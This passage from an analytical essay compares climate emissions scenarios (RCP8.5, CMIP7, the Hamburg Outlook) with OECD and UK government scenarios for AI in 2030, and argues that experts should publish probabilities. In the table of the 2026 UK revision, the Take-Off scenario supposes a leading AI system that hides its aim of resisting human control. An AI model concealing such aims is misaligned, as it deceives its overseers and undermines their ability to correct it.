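Publishing a probability for an emissions scenario could change policy and so make the figure wrong. Experts could avoid this by attaching a condition, for example by giving a probability of 0.4 if governments pass no new climate laws, so that passing such laws would not show the figure was wrong. They could also allow for the reaction in advance. If announcing a probability *p* leads to an actual probability of 0.5 − 0.5*p*, then announcing one third gives an accurate forecast, because 0.5 − 0.5 × ⅓ = ⅓. The economist Herbert Simon and others showed in 1954 that forecasters can find such a figure whenever people's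 response varies smoothly with the forecast. Nobody knows how emissions would respond to a forecast, so the calculation has little practical use, but it shows that experts can give probabilities even when people react to them. The real reaction may also be small, since emissions rose for decades while the IPCC published its warnings.

How far the argument from choice applies also depends on who is using the scenarios. Negotiators at a climate summit are deciding what emissions will be, so it would be odd for them to look up the probability that they will succeed and then plan around it. But for an engineer designing an embankment in Bangladesh, which produces less than 1 percent of the world's emissions, the choices of China, India and the United States are outside events. She needs to know how likely they are to decide how high to build, and the fact that humanity is free to choose doesn't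 help her with that.

The IPCC (2007) later described both positions without choosing between them. Some thought that experts should assign the probabilities, because decision-makers would otherwise do so without using established techniques for controlling bias. Others saw deep uncertainty and feared that experts' probabilities would misrepresent it.

Ho, Budescu and Bosetti (2019), in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, asked experts for subjective probabilities of future emissions and found that the experts considered some scenarios more likely than others. Experts can therefore assign probabilities to emissions scenarios, but nobody can check how accurate those probabilities are until much later in the century.

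### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

In 2011 climate modellers adopted four new pathways, each named after the extra energy the Earth would be absorbing in 2100. In the highest, RCP8.5, this is 8.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. RCP8.5 assumes no climate policy, a large population and an enormous expansion of coal. Its emissions were high even for a world without climate policy, at about the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios published by then. That percentile only ranks RCP8.5 among published scenarios, which are not a random sample of possible futures.

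Many researchers who used RCP8.5 treated it as the normal case. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, reported that a sizeable portion of recent climate impact studies had focused on it, and that people frequently called it "business as usual". The phrase suggests that RCP8.5 will probably happen unless society makes a concerted effort to cut emissions.

Researchers studying crop yields or heatwaves want to compare a world that acts on climate change with one that doesn't. RCP8.5 was the obvious choice for the second because the other three pathways all had lower emissions, and no published probabilities showed how likely it was. In effect, the label "business as usual" became the likelihood that most readers saw, and the people who supplied it were often specialists in crops or heatwaves with no particular knowledge of energy markets. Schneider had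 predicted something close to this, though the users he described spread their odds evenly, while these researchers put nearly all of theirs on the highest-emissions pathway.

In *Emissions*, published in *Nature* in January 2020, Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist, and Glen Peters, who studies emissions at the research centre CICERO in Oslo, asked researchers to stop using the worst-case scenario, RCP8.5, as the most likely outcome. They pointed out that coal use would have to rise about fivefold by the end of the century to follow RCP8.5. They thought the policies already in place made warming of about 3 °C more likely.

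The climate scientist Michael Mann replied the same day in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), contrasting the 3 °C with the range of 3 to 5 °C that people usually cite from IPCC projections. Part of the disagreement over such figures is about the climate, not coal. If warmer soils and thawing permafrost release more carbon than models project, carbon dioxide in the air could reach RCP8.5 levels even if people emit less than in that scenario.

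Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy for people to drop the term "business as usual" but did not find the change very substantive. That seems to understate the label's effect. If a study reports the damage in a "business as usual" world, readers will expect that damage and overestimate how much of it a climate policy would prevent.

Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues offered a stronger defence in 2020, arguing that total emissions since 2005 had stayed within about 1 percent of RCP8.5 and that the pathway was still useful for planning up to the middle of the century. After Hausfather and Peters criticised this, Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) maintained in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters* that RCP8.5 was "neither problematic nor misleading". But a close match over fifteen years is weak evidence about 2100, because all four pathways start from roughly the same emissions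 and take decades to separate. The early years matter most, though, to someone building a road that will last until 2045.

RCP8.5 also has uses that don't depend on its being likely. Its strong warming stands out from natural year-to-year variation, which helps scientists study how rainfall or sea ice responds. It can also serve as a stress test. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), a Canadian group that advises on regional climate, asked who the pathway was useful for, and in which contexts.

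Whether RCP8.5 is a good basis for planning depends partly on its probability. Suppose a flood barrier costs £30 million and will only be needed in a world like RCP8.5. A harbour that would otherwise lose £100 million should buy the barrier if the probability of such a world is above 0.3. A chemical works that would otherwise lose £3 billion should buy it if the probability is above 0.01. RCP8.5 could therefore be a bad basis for planning the harbour and a good one for planning the chemical works. The owners don't need a precise figure, but they do need to know whether the probability is nearer to 0.3 or 0.003.

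### The highest plausible scenario

A new generation of scenarios is now replacing these. ScenarioMIP, the project that chooses the scenarios climate models run for the IPCC's assessments, published a draft in January 2025 and the final design in April 2026. The design has seven scenarios, named after their emissions. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, write that emissions as high as in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible". They cite the falling cost of renewable energy, the arrival of climate policy, and the recent trend in emissions.

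Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the highest scenario of each generation through the same simple climate model.

| Highest scenario | Published | Median warming by 2100 | 5 to 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1FI | 2000 | 4.6 °C | 3.5–6.1 °C |
| RCP8.5 | 2011 | 4.9 °C | 3.7–6.5 °C |
| SSP5-8.5 | Late 2010s | 4.6 °C | 3.5–6.2 °C |
| High | 2026 | 3.3 °C | 2.6–4.4 °C |

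In the High scenario, people emit about 3,820 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2024 and 2100, around half as much as in SSP5-8.5. The percentages in the last column cover only uncertainty about how the climate responds to a given amount of emissions, not uncertainty about the emissions themselves. The range for High therefore does not mean that warming has a 95 percent chance of staying below 4.4 °C. The IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, a summary from the consortium of modellers who produce emissions scenarios, notes that warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100, which the word "retired" might lead people to forget.

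Van Vuuren and colleagues are unusually open about what they mean by plausible. They define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring", and an implausible one as too unlikely to be relevant to the purposes of the exercise. Plausibility in this usage therefore depends on probability, although they set no numerical threshold and call plausibility a subjective judgement.

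They still decline to give probabilities. They acknowledge that other researchers have produced probabilistic projections of emissions, but say these rest on methodological choices and subjective judgements that the research community does not widely share. That is a fair criticism, but it applies equally to judging whether a likelihood is negligible. People can agree to exclude 4.6 °C and include 3.3 °C while assigning very different probabilities to each.

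The team does make some comparisons of likelihood. It designed the High scenario to have emissions "as high as plausible" and the Very Low scenario to keep warming as low as plausible, and expects people to consider both less likely than the scenarios in between. It also says that High is not "business as usual", which should prevent some of the confusion that surrounded RCP8.5. In High, governments roll back their climate policies, nationalism and regional conflict make climate a lower priority, and renewable energy stops getting cheaper, perhaps because some regions run short of materials. The natural candidate for a new "business as usual" is the Medium scenario, which keeps policies as they stood in 2025 and reaches 2.9 °C of warming. Van Vuuren and colleagues warn against treating that as the most likely outcome either. Readers may do so anyway because it is in the middle and they have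 no better guide, as managers at Shell did when the planners gave them three scenarios.

The judgment that High is plausible also depends on a large assumption, which is that the scenario's own consequences don't affect it. All the scenarios leave out the damage that climate change would do to farming, economic growth and energy use, partly because other researchers will estimate this damage afterwards and would count it twice if the scenarios already included it. But a world more than 3 °C warmer might be too poor to emit so much, or its people might be frightened enough to stop. Nordmann's "plausibility squared" is useful here, because the modellers have judged an event inside a world that they don't expect to exist in that form.

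*The apocalypse machine rolls on*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, challenged the draft over who had decided that 3.3 °C was the limit. It argued that without a formal assessment of plausibility, modellers would choose the highest scenario on unknown grounds, and that they have an interest in extreme scenarios because these are useful in research with models.

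The second half of the complaint is partly right, since Van Vuuren and colleagues want High so that they can study tipping points and extreme weather. But the process was fairly open. According to ScenarioMIP (2023), 78 people attended the first meeting, 41 online. An advisory group of about 80 people then commented on a draft, and two open reviews followed. The team also checked High against estimates of fossil fuel supplies. High would use up far more than the known reserves that companies can extract at current prices, but much less than the total that may be in the ground. Readers still lack a stated test that High passes and a slightly higher scenario would fail.

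### What "have become implausible" left unclear

The retirement of the old scenario soon became a political story. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), President Trump posted in May 2026 that the UN's top climate committee had admitted that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!", and some on the right took the change as a sign that global warming was no significant threat. Carbon Brief's *Trump’s false claims about the IPCC and ‘RCP8.5’ climate scenario* explained that the IPCC had made no such admission. RCP8.5 was also never a forecast, though climate modellers were blamed as if it had been. Shell's planners had likewise said they were not making a forecast, but they were given credit for one.

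The modellers made the mistake easier by saying that the scenario had "become" implausible, which could mean either that the world has changed or that the scenario was always unlikely and people have now noticed. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) joined the debate over which explanation is right in *On the death of RCP8.5*, and Hausfather has since roughly estimated the contribution of each. Projected warming by 2100 is about 1.7 °C lower under today's policies than in SSP5-8.5. He attributes about 0.7 °C of that gap to real progress in cutting emissions, and the rest to a baseline that was never particularly likely.

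Both political sides would have had less room to exaggerate if the modellers had published even a crude probability in 2011. They could, for example, have given a future at least as bad as RCP8.5 a probability of 0.1 and then lowered it to 0.01 in 2026. Nobody could fairly have called the first figure a prediction of disaster, and campaigners would have found it harder to present the scenario as the normal course of events. The change would also have shown how much the modellers thought the outlook had improved. When a scenario can only be labelled plausible or implausible, the label has to change in a single step, which looks like a reversal even if opinion has moved gradually.

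The 0.1 probability could also have done harm if governments had dismissed it as too small to worry about, as defenders of Shell's approach would expect. But in this case, without a probability, many people planned or campaigned around the top scenario instead of taking the whole range seriously.

### The Hamburg procedure

Van Vuuren and colleagues judged plausibility mainly from costs, policies and trends. CLICCS, a large research programme on climate and society at the University of Hamburg, has tried to develop an explicit procedure for the social side of this judgement. It published the first *Hamburg Climate Futures Outlook* in 2021. According to the 2023 edition, the Outlook aims to find climate futures that are "not merely possible but also plausible".

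The researchers start with a particular future, usually one in which the world reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. (They call this deep decarbonization.) They then examine ten social drivers that could bring it about:

- UN climate governance
- transnational initiatives
- climate-related regulation
- climate protests and social movements
- climate litigation
- corporate responses
- fossil-fuel divestment, in which investors sell their shares in oil, gas and coal companies
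- consumption patterns
- the media
- knowledge production

For each driver, CLICCS's *Hamburg Climate Futures Outlook* begins with a theoretical model of how change happens and compares it with the available evidence. For litigation, for instance, it would examine whether court cases are forcing governments and companies to cut emissions, and what helps or hinders this. The process must be under way and strong enough, not just possible in principle. This is stricter than the evidence rule for the Phoenix scenarios, which a precedent from another city could satisfy.

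The second edition had 63 contributing authors, from the natural and social sciences, economics and law, and more than 20 reviewers from Germany and abroad, according to the German Climate Computing Centre (DKRZ, 2023). That edition added six physical processes to the ten drivers. It found that thawing permafrost, a less stable Atlantic circulation and the dieback of the Amazon forest could each moderately reduce the plausibility of meeting the Paris Agreement's temperature goals, but that social change currently matters more.

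| Edition | Main verdicts |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Net zero by 2050 is not plausible. Warming by 2100 of less than 1.7 °C, or more than 4.9 °C, is not plausible |
| 2023 | Limiting warming to 1.5 °C is not plausible. Staying well below 2 °C can become plausible if ambition, implementation and knowledge improve |
| 2024 | Net zero by 2050 is still not plausible, with no overall shift since 2023 |

The temperature range in the first row comes from the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, one of the institutions involved. The latest edition, from 2024, also looks at how communities adapt to climate change. It found in nine case studies from around the world that most people were coping or adjusting in small steps, and that sustainable adaptation was barely happening.

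In both 2023 and 2024, none of the ten drivers supported net zero by 2050. CLICCS's *Hamburg Climate Futures Outlook* identifies corporate responses, consumption and the lack of effective divestment as the main obstacles in 2024. Many of the other drivers reduce emissions, but not fast enough. This breakdown, which had no equivalent on the NanoFutures website, is the most useful part of the procedure because a reader who disagrees with the verdict can say which driver the researchers have misjudged.

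The procedure also deals quite well with Grübler and Nakicenovic's worry about choice. The verdicts describe what is plausible "currently", and the researchers say what would have to change for a better future to become plausible, so governments can respond without proving the researchers wrong. But this makes the verdicts very hard to test. If the world reaches net zero in 2050, CLICCS can reply that the drivers changed after 2024. A probability that some driver will change by the next edition would be easier to check and would take the researchers little extra work.

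Zero out of ten is also easy to interpret. If five drivers supported net zero and five did not, the researchers would have to decide how much each one counts, and whether strong regulation can make up for consumers who fly more every year. They would then face much the same problem as someone assigning a probability.

The first edition applied the social test to deep cuts in emissions but, as DKRZ notes, not yet to rising emissions. A future in which emissions double also needs social drivers, such as investors who will pay for new coal mines and voters who will tolerate the smoke. Ruling out low-emissions futures on social grounds while testing high-emissions ones only on technology and economics could make the future look worse than the evidence warrants.

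The largest difficulty is that ScenarioMIP and CLICCS disagree about what is plausible. In ScenarioMIP's Very Low scenario, carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero around the middle of the century and median warming in 2100 is 1.6 °C. Van Vuuren and colleagues count this scenario as plausible, but CLICCS has found in every edition of its Hamburg Climate Futures Outlook that net zero by 2050 is not plausible.

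The two groups may agree on how likely net zero around 2050 is. CLICCS calls an outcome "not plausible" if people cannot realistically expect it to happen, while Van Vuuren and colleagues call an outcome plausible if its likelihood is more than negligible. If net zero around 2050 had a probability of, say, 0.05, both verdicts would be correct. A finance minister who read only the verdicts would see two groups of experts contradicting each other, and could not tell that both might accept the same probability.

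## OECD and UK government scenarios for AI in 2030

The OECD and the British government have both published scenarios for AI in 2030. They follow climate modellers in calling several futures plausible without saying how likely each one is. Climate scenarios run to 2100, so most of their judgments of plausibility will take decades to check, but AI has already changed enough to check some of the judgments made about it.

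In February 2026, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on economic policy, published the working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes four scenarios, which differ in how fast the most capable AI systems improve after 2025.

| Scenario | AI in mid-2030 | Longest software task | Historical parallel |
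|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Much the same as in 2025, and still in need of detailed prompting and checking | 4 hours | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster around 1960 |
| Progress Slows | A useful assistant for well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days | 2 days | Antibiotics, which became harder to discover after the 1960s |
| Progress Continues | Able to do many month-long professional tasks on a computer, under broad human direction | 24 days | Moore's law, the steady doubling of chips' computing power |
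| Progress Accelerates | As good as people or better at most or all cognitive tasks | Over a month | DNA sequencing, whose cost fell faster and faster from 2000 to 2020 |

Hobbs and colleagues extrapolated task lengths from tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Each length is the time a human expert would need for a task that the AI completes in half of its attempts. The best systems had reached 137 minutes, and the length was doubling every seven months. In Progress Continues, it keeps doubling at that rate. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30 percent longer than the one before, while in Progress Accelerates each comes 10 percent faster. In Progress Stalls, there is only one more doubling. They count 24 hours to a day, so a task length of 24 days means about 580 hours of work, or more than three months in an office.

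They call the 10 percent "relatively arbitrary", but the projected date depends heavily on it. At 30 percent, AI would reach the level of Progress Accelerates in 2027. At 3 percent it might take until 2034, and with no speed-up until 2037. This is a good reason to distrust any single date, but a weaker reason to avoid probabilities, since a forecaster can spread a probability over all those years.

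### How the OECD judged plausibility

Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the research and interviewed nine experts, including Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro of Osaka University, and Jonas Sandbrink of Britain's AI Security Institute. An OECD expert group on AI futures then reviewed the draft scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues chose the interviewees for their knowledge of computer science or robotics, so, like the scientists who vetted the NanoFutures scenes, they were better placed to judge the scenarios' technology than the society around it. AI progress could also stall because of falling investment, public caution or a shortage of electricity, and specialists in finance or energy would know more about those.

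For each scenario, the authors list evidence on both sides, so a reader who disagrees with a verdict can point to the item that seems wrong. The arguments for a stall are that larger models seem to bring smaller gains than developers hoped, and that training models to reason may help only with subjects like mathematics and coding. The arguments against it are that past trends make some useful new algorithms likely, and that even disappointing methods will probably bring some improvement. The evidence for acceleration is AI's growing part in writing software and improving algorithms. The evidence against it is a randomised trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20 percent, although the developers believed the tools had sped them up. Other trials found gains of 26 and 30 percent.

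The OECD authors conclude that the evidence is "insufficient to discount any of the scenarios". This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to remove a scenario, whereas Nordmann and Wiek et al. put it on whoever proposes one. Few scenarios would fail the OECD test. The authors reach the same conclusion about eight variants of the scenarios, including one in which AI surpasses the most capable people at most or all tasks by 2030. The plausible range therefore runs from a plateau to superintelligence, and almost no outcome in 2030 other than a decline in AI capabilities could show that it was wrong.

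When interviewers asked the experts what level of AI performance they expected by 2030, their answers matched only the middle two scenarios, Progress Slows and Progress Continues. All nine thought a wide range of outcomes plausible, but only some included a halt in that range, and only some included Progress Accelerates or superintelligence. Others doubted that AI would match people even decades from now. The executive summary leaves out what the experts expected, though a minister would probably want to know it.

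Even the full paper by Hobbs and colleagues does not report how many experts expected each level. Those counts would not give probabilities anyway, because an expert who expects Progress Continues might give it a probability of 0.4 or 0.9. (On Shackle's scale of surprise, all four scenarios could score zero.) One more question, such as how likely it was that AI in 2030 would be no better than in 2025, would have taken a minute of each interview. Nine answers would not make a reliable forecast, but a ministry could have seen whether the experts put the probability closer to 0.02 or 0.3.

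The authors explain that uncertainty about AI makes it difficult to assign likelihoods, and that the experts had little confidence in their own predictions. Low confidence is a reason to spread probability widely over the outcomes. They also note that their scenarios do not cover every possibility. On the speed of progress alone, however, the four scenarios leave few gaps, and defining them by task length could close those gaps. By mid-2030, the longest software task that AI completes half the time will be under 12 hours, between 12 hours and a week, between a week and a month, or longer. Exactly one of these must be true, provided someone still runs the test, so Shell's complete-list argument does not apply here, and each expert could have divided a probability of 1 among the four ranges.

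### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The British government's scenarios are older. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) began work on *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) to prepare for the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023. The report is dated January 2024, but the government did not publish it until April 2025. It defines a plausible scenario as one that "the experts we spoke to generally felt" could happen, so plausibility in the report depends on the opinions of a particular group of experts.

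More than 70 experts contributed. GO-Science listed 27 uncertainties about AI and grouped them into five:

- how capable AI becomes
- who owns it and can get access to it
- how safe it is
- how widely people and businesses use it
- how far countries cooperate

The team then described two extreme outcomes for each of the five uncertainties, such as tightly controlled access and open access, giving 32 possible combinations. It compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted on those, and the final five were the ones they found diverse and interesting enough.

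A few such judgements can remove many futures. Suppose the team decides that unsafe AI and very wide use cannot occur together. The other three uncertainties can combine in eight ways, so this one decision removes eight of the 32 combinations. Four such decisions can be enough to reduce the 32 to 13. The method also treats a pair of outcomes with a probability of 0.05 the same as one with a probability of 0.0001 if the team finds both implausible.

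Choosing scenarios for diversity and interest makes sense for a stress test, because five similar scenarios would test very little. But people voting on those criteria can easily pass over a future that is likely but dull. None of the five selected scenarios scored above 3 out of 5 for international cooperation. GO-Science also deliberately left out futures that were mostly favourable, though it said they were not implausible. Officials who read only the five scenarios could form a gloomier view of AI than the experts held.

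The team also assumed that the British government would introduce no new AI policies, so that officials could test their own ideas against each scenario. Yet the report calls it "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing", so all five plausible scenarios rest partly on an assumption that the team considers implausible. The assumption is defensible, just as a doctor can usefully describe how a disease would progress without treatment, but "plausible" then means only that a scenario could happen if the government did nothing. The assumption probably matters more for British jobs than for the capability of AI systems that American and Chinese companies build.

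GO-Science also held workshops with 32 members of the public, each of whom attended two. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, powerful open models cause accidents and attacks. Participants found this largely plausible, and some said it was already starting. They regarded AI Disrupts the Workforce as inevitable. They were divided over AI Disappoints, in which progress is slow and investors lose interest. Some found it realistic because earlier technologies had failed to live up to the hype, while others expected society to keep pushing for the next big thing. Participants liked this scenario best, so their preferences alone do not seem to have determined what they found plausible.

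The experts also disagreed about Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, a scenario with a system so general that nobody can fully test it. Some thought its outcomes were implausible by 2030, while others thought them plausible enough to be worth planning for. Probability estimates would have shown how far apart the two groups were.

### What changed in June 2026

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a revision produced with the AI Security Institute and Britain's technology ministry, rewrote all the scenarios. It made job losses a separate sixth uncertainty because firms can use AI widely without replacing many workers. It also grouped the scenarios by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off.

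| 2023 scenario | Closest 2026 scenario | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | AI still improves a good deal, and the fall in investment comes in 2028 instead of 2025 |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Progress slows, and the benefits of open models get more attention |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Many more firms use AI, because mass job losses would require it |
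| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, with parts of Unpredictable Advanced AI | Take-Off | The leading system hides its aim of resisting human control |
| None | Augmented Growth | AI mostly helps workers, and safety research goes well |

The most important change in the revision is at the bottom of the range, where even a capability score of 1 out of 5 means systems "substantially more capable than those available today". The plausible outcomes therefore no longer include a stall. GO-Science's explanation is that AI is "unlikely to conclusively disappoint", which is a judgement of probability, although the revision excludes the likelihood of each scenario from its scope.

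Four months earlier, the OECD authors had said that nobody could discount a stall. The two teams had access to some of the same people. GO-Science lists Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, among the outside experts who reviewed its work or gave advice, and Sandbrink's institute helped produce the revision. The British team may have seen newer evidence, or it may have excluded outcomes that the OECD authors also thought unlikely but kept. The verdicts alone do not show which explanation is right, and the same was true of the two groups of climate researchers who disagreed about net zero.

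GO-Science writes that, unlike risk, uncertainty "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". Its own revision is a partial counterexample. Between 2023 and 2026, its researchers collected more data and then raised the lowest outcome they considered plausible. They reduced the uncertainty without resolving it, and could have used a probability to record by how much.

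The revision's key findings also include many statements about likelihood. By 2030, AI systems "will likely operate even more autonomously", and a few companies will probably still dominate the most advanced AI. GO-Science says these findings are not predictions and only indicate a direction of travel. In Open Frontier, one of the five scenarios, many companies and countries compete to build the most advanced systems. GO-Science evidently considers this central feature of the scenario less likely than not, and readers could plan better if they knew whether its probability was 0.3 or 0.03. Officials must also judge probabilities in a separate exercise on "low probability, high impact events", since they could not otherwise tell which events belong in it.

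Departments can also introduce weights when they use the scenarios. The health department treated highly capable AI as a baseline assumption and tested its strategies against only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, which in effect gave the two slower scenarios a probability of zero. It reasoned that the question for the health service was how to deploy and govern advanced AI, not whether it would exist. That may be right, but the exercise could not show how much money the department would waste if progress slowed.

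### A stress test with three policies

The 2023 report called a few actions "low regret", including teaching people to use AI and reducing bias in AI systems. When a policy helps in some scenarios and wastes money in others, officials need some other way to decide whether to adopt it.

Officials can choose between policies without probabilities by comparing regrets. A policy's regret in a scenario is how much worse it does than the best policy for that scenario. Under a rule the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, officials find each policy's largest regret and choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

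Suppose a labour ministry worries that its unemployment insurance system could not cope with sudden mass job losses. It can keep the present system, replace it in stages for £4 billion, or replace it at once for £9 billion. The table shows invented costs, in billions of pounds, under each of the OECD's four scenarios. The costs include the damage from late payments, and regrets are in brackets.

| Policy | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | Largest regret |
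|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present system | 0 (0) | 6 (1) | 15 (5) | 30 (17) | 17 |
| Replace it in stages | 4 (4) | 5 (0) | 11 (1) | 19 (6) | 6 |
| Replace it at once | 9 (9) | 9 (4) | 10 (0) | 13 (0) | 9 |

The ministry chooses to replace the system in stages because that option has the smallest maximum regret. Suppose an official who has read the British revision then says that a stall is no longer plausible, and the ministry drops that column. The largest regret for replacing the system at once falls from 9 to 4, while the figures for the other two options stay at 17 and 6. The ministry therefore replaces the system at once, committing another £5 billion although none of the costs has changed. If it had followed the OECD paper, it would have kept the stall and replaced the system in stages.

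The ministry can avoid this sudden switch by asking how probable a stall would have to be to justify replacing the system in stages. Compared with replacing it all at once, this saves £5 billion if progress stalls and £4 billion if it slows, but costs £1 billion more if progress continues and £6 billion more if it accelerates. If the other three scenarios are equally likely when there is no stall, replacing the system in stages costs £1 billion more on average across them. With a probability *p* of a stall, the two policies have the same expected cost when 5*p* = 1 − *p*, so *p* is one sixth, or about 0.17.

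If a stall is more probable than that, the ministry should replace the system in stages; otherwise, it should replace it all at once. Keeping the present system is cheapest only if the probability of a stall is above about 0.57. An official who gives a stall a probability of 0.1 could reasonably call it plausible and still be right to ignore it in this decision.

The break-even point also depends on the weights of the other scenarios. The OECD's interviewees mostly expected Progress Slows or Progress Continues. If the ministry rules out a stall and considers those two equally likely, replacing the system at once is cheaper on average only when the probability of acceleration is above 0.2. Under the regret rule, the ministry would replace the system at once even if that probability were 0.01, because the rule includes every scenario on the list regardless of its probability and omits all others.

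The statistician Herman Chernoff also criticised the rule in 1954 because removing an option it rejects can change which of the remaining options it selects. Suppose the ministry keeps all four scenarios but removes the option of keeping the present system, which it was not going to choose. The lowest cost in a stall is now 4 instead of 0, so the largest regret is 6 for going in stages and 5 for replacing the system at once. The ministry therefore switches to replacing the system at once. Comparing expected costs avoids this problem.

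GO-Science asks officials to look for policies that hold up across the scenarios, and suggests giving priority to actions common to more than one, but it does not prescribe the regret rule. Counting scenarios also weights them. Progress slows in two of the five, continues in two and takes off in one, so an action that helps only in a slowdown counts twice as much as one that helps only in a take-off. The weights come from how the scenarios happen to divide up the future, as they do with the IPCC's families of emissions scenarios.

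Officials could also avoid committing too early. GO-Science tells them to ask what measurements would show which future they were moving towards. The ministry could start replacing the system in stages and speed up if, say, AI began to do most of the work of payroll departments. This is probably the best plan if speeding up later would add little cost. The ministry would still have to decide how much evidence should trigger the change, which depends on how probable acceleration seemed beforehand.

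### The slow-progress scenarios in December 2026

In AI Disappoints, an "AI bust" in 2025 causes a brief financial crisis, and investors later turn to fusion energy and quantum computing. By 2030, AI systems still struggle with multi-step tasks such as complex reasoning and usually need close supervision.

The bust did not happen in 2025. According to GO-Science, outside funding for AI companies grew by more than 200 percent that year. However, the 2025 events were only suggestions about how the world might reach the scenario, and investors could still lose interest before 2030.

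The scenario has been less accurate about what AI can do. In July 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner described, in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, how one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude had translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days. People rarely lose a technology once they have it, so a scenario that requires AI to be weaker in 2030 than it was in 2026 has in effect already failed. The scenario has been more accurate about slow adoption. GO-Science reports that only about a quarter of British firms were using AI in 2026, and that fewer than a third of employees at those firms used it.

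The Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario begins with a shortage of advanced chips in 2025, which pushes open-source developers towards models that need less computing power. The shortage did not happen on the scale the scenario required. In October 2026, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled every nine months since 2024. But in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek did release a system that it had trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs. The scenario's main breakthrough comes in the late 2020s, so it is too early to judge the rest.

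The Progress Stalls scenario became outdated fastest. It was based on evidence up to October 2025 and described AI in mid-2030 that could complete software tasks of about four hours half the time. According to GO-Science, METR's figure was already about 12 hours by February 2026, when the OECD published the paper. If the length doubled every seven months, going from 137 minutes to 12 hours would take about 17 months, but it took less than a year.

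The AI in the scenario could also do only some university-level mathematics, and it struggled with unfamiliar problems. In December 2026 *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. AI also improved quickly at unfamiliar problems. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of it, but the best models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard version, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

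Some parts of the scenario still fit, such as its robots, which can handle only simple tasks in controlled settings, or harder ones after a lot of special training. In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. This was a proof of concept in a fairly controlled setting.

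AI also does less well on real work than METR's figure might suggest. OpenAI reported that month, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, that its agents had completed an estimated 46 percent of their research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That is not far from the level Progress Stalls gives for 2030. But the figure had doubled in seven months, from 23 percent in March, which is hard to describe as a stall.

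Hobbs and colleagues wrote that the plateau could start later, with AI advancing quickly until 2027 and then not improving further. In that case, progress would still stall before 2030, but at a much higher level than in their scenario. A ministry that had planned for AI needing detailed prompting and constant checking would be badly prepared for this.

Within about five months, even the revised British minimum looked low, at least in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In Slow Burn, published in June 2026, AI systems in 2030 remain limited at producing novel insights. In November 2026 three computer scientists, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, posted a fast new method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been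 drinking wine in my kitchen*.

Slow Burn has been more accurate about AI research. In that scenario, AI speeds up the research but does not fully automate it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. One model achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and the other 2 percent.

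It is unclear what it would mean for progress to "continue". GO-Science says that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months, but it also reports that the length for software tasks rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling about every three months. AI would be able to complete tasks that take a person a working month, or 160 hours, in spring 2028 on the slower trend and in early 2027 on the faster one. In Transformation Economy, where progress continues, AI reaches roughly that level in 2029. This later date may be reasonable, because the scenario covers most remote work, while the trend covers only software tasks that AI completes half the time.

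The OECD paper may still have been right to call a stall plausible in February 2026. But, as with the NanoFutures panel, readers cannot tell from that verdict whether the experts tend to underestimate the technology. If each of the nine experts had given a probability that the best systems would be no better by the end of 2026, readers could now compare those numbers with what happened and adjust how they interpret the panel's next judgement.

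The investment slump raises a similar problem. It comes in 2025 in AI Disappoints and in 2028 in Slow Burn, and a later revision could move it again. That could be reasonable. If a slump has a probability of 0.1 in any year, two years without one do not make it less likely, and the chance of at least one in the next three years is still about 0.27. But the scenario writers might instead have come to think a slump much less likely and kept it as a useful test. A finance ministry deciding how much to set aside for a slump would need to know which explanation is right.

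## The dispute over probabilities of AI catastrophe

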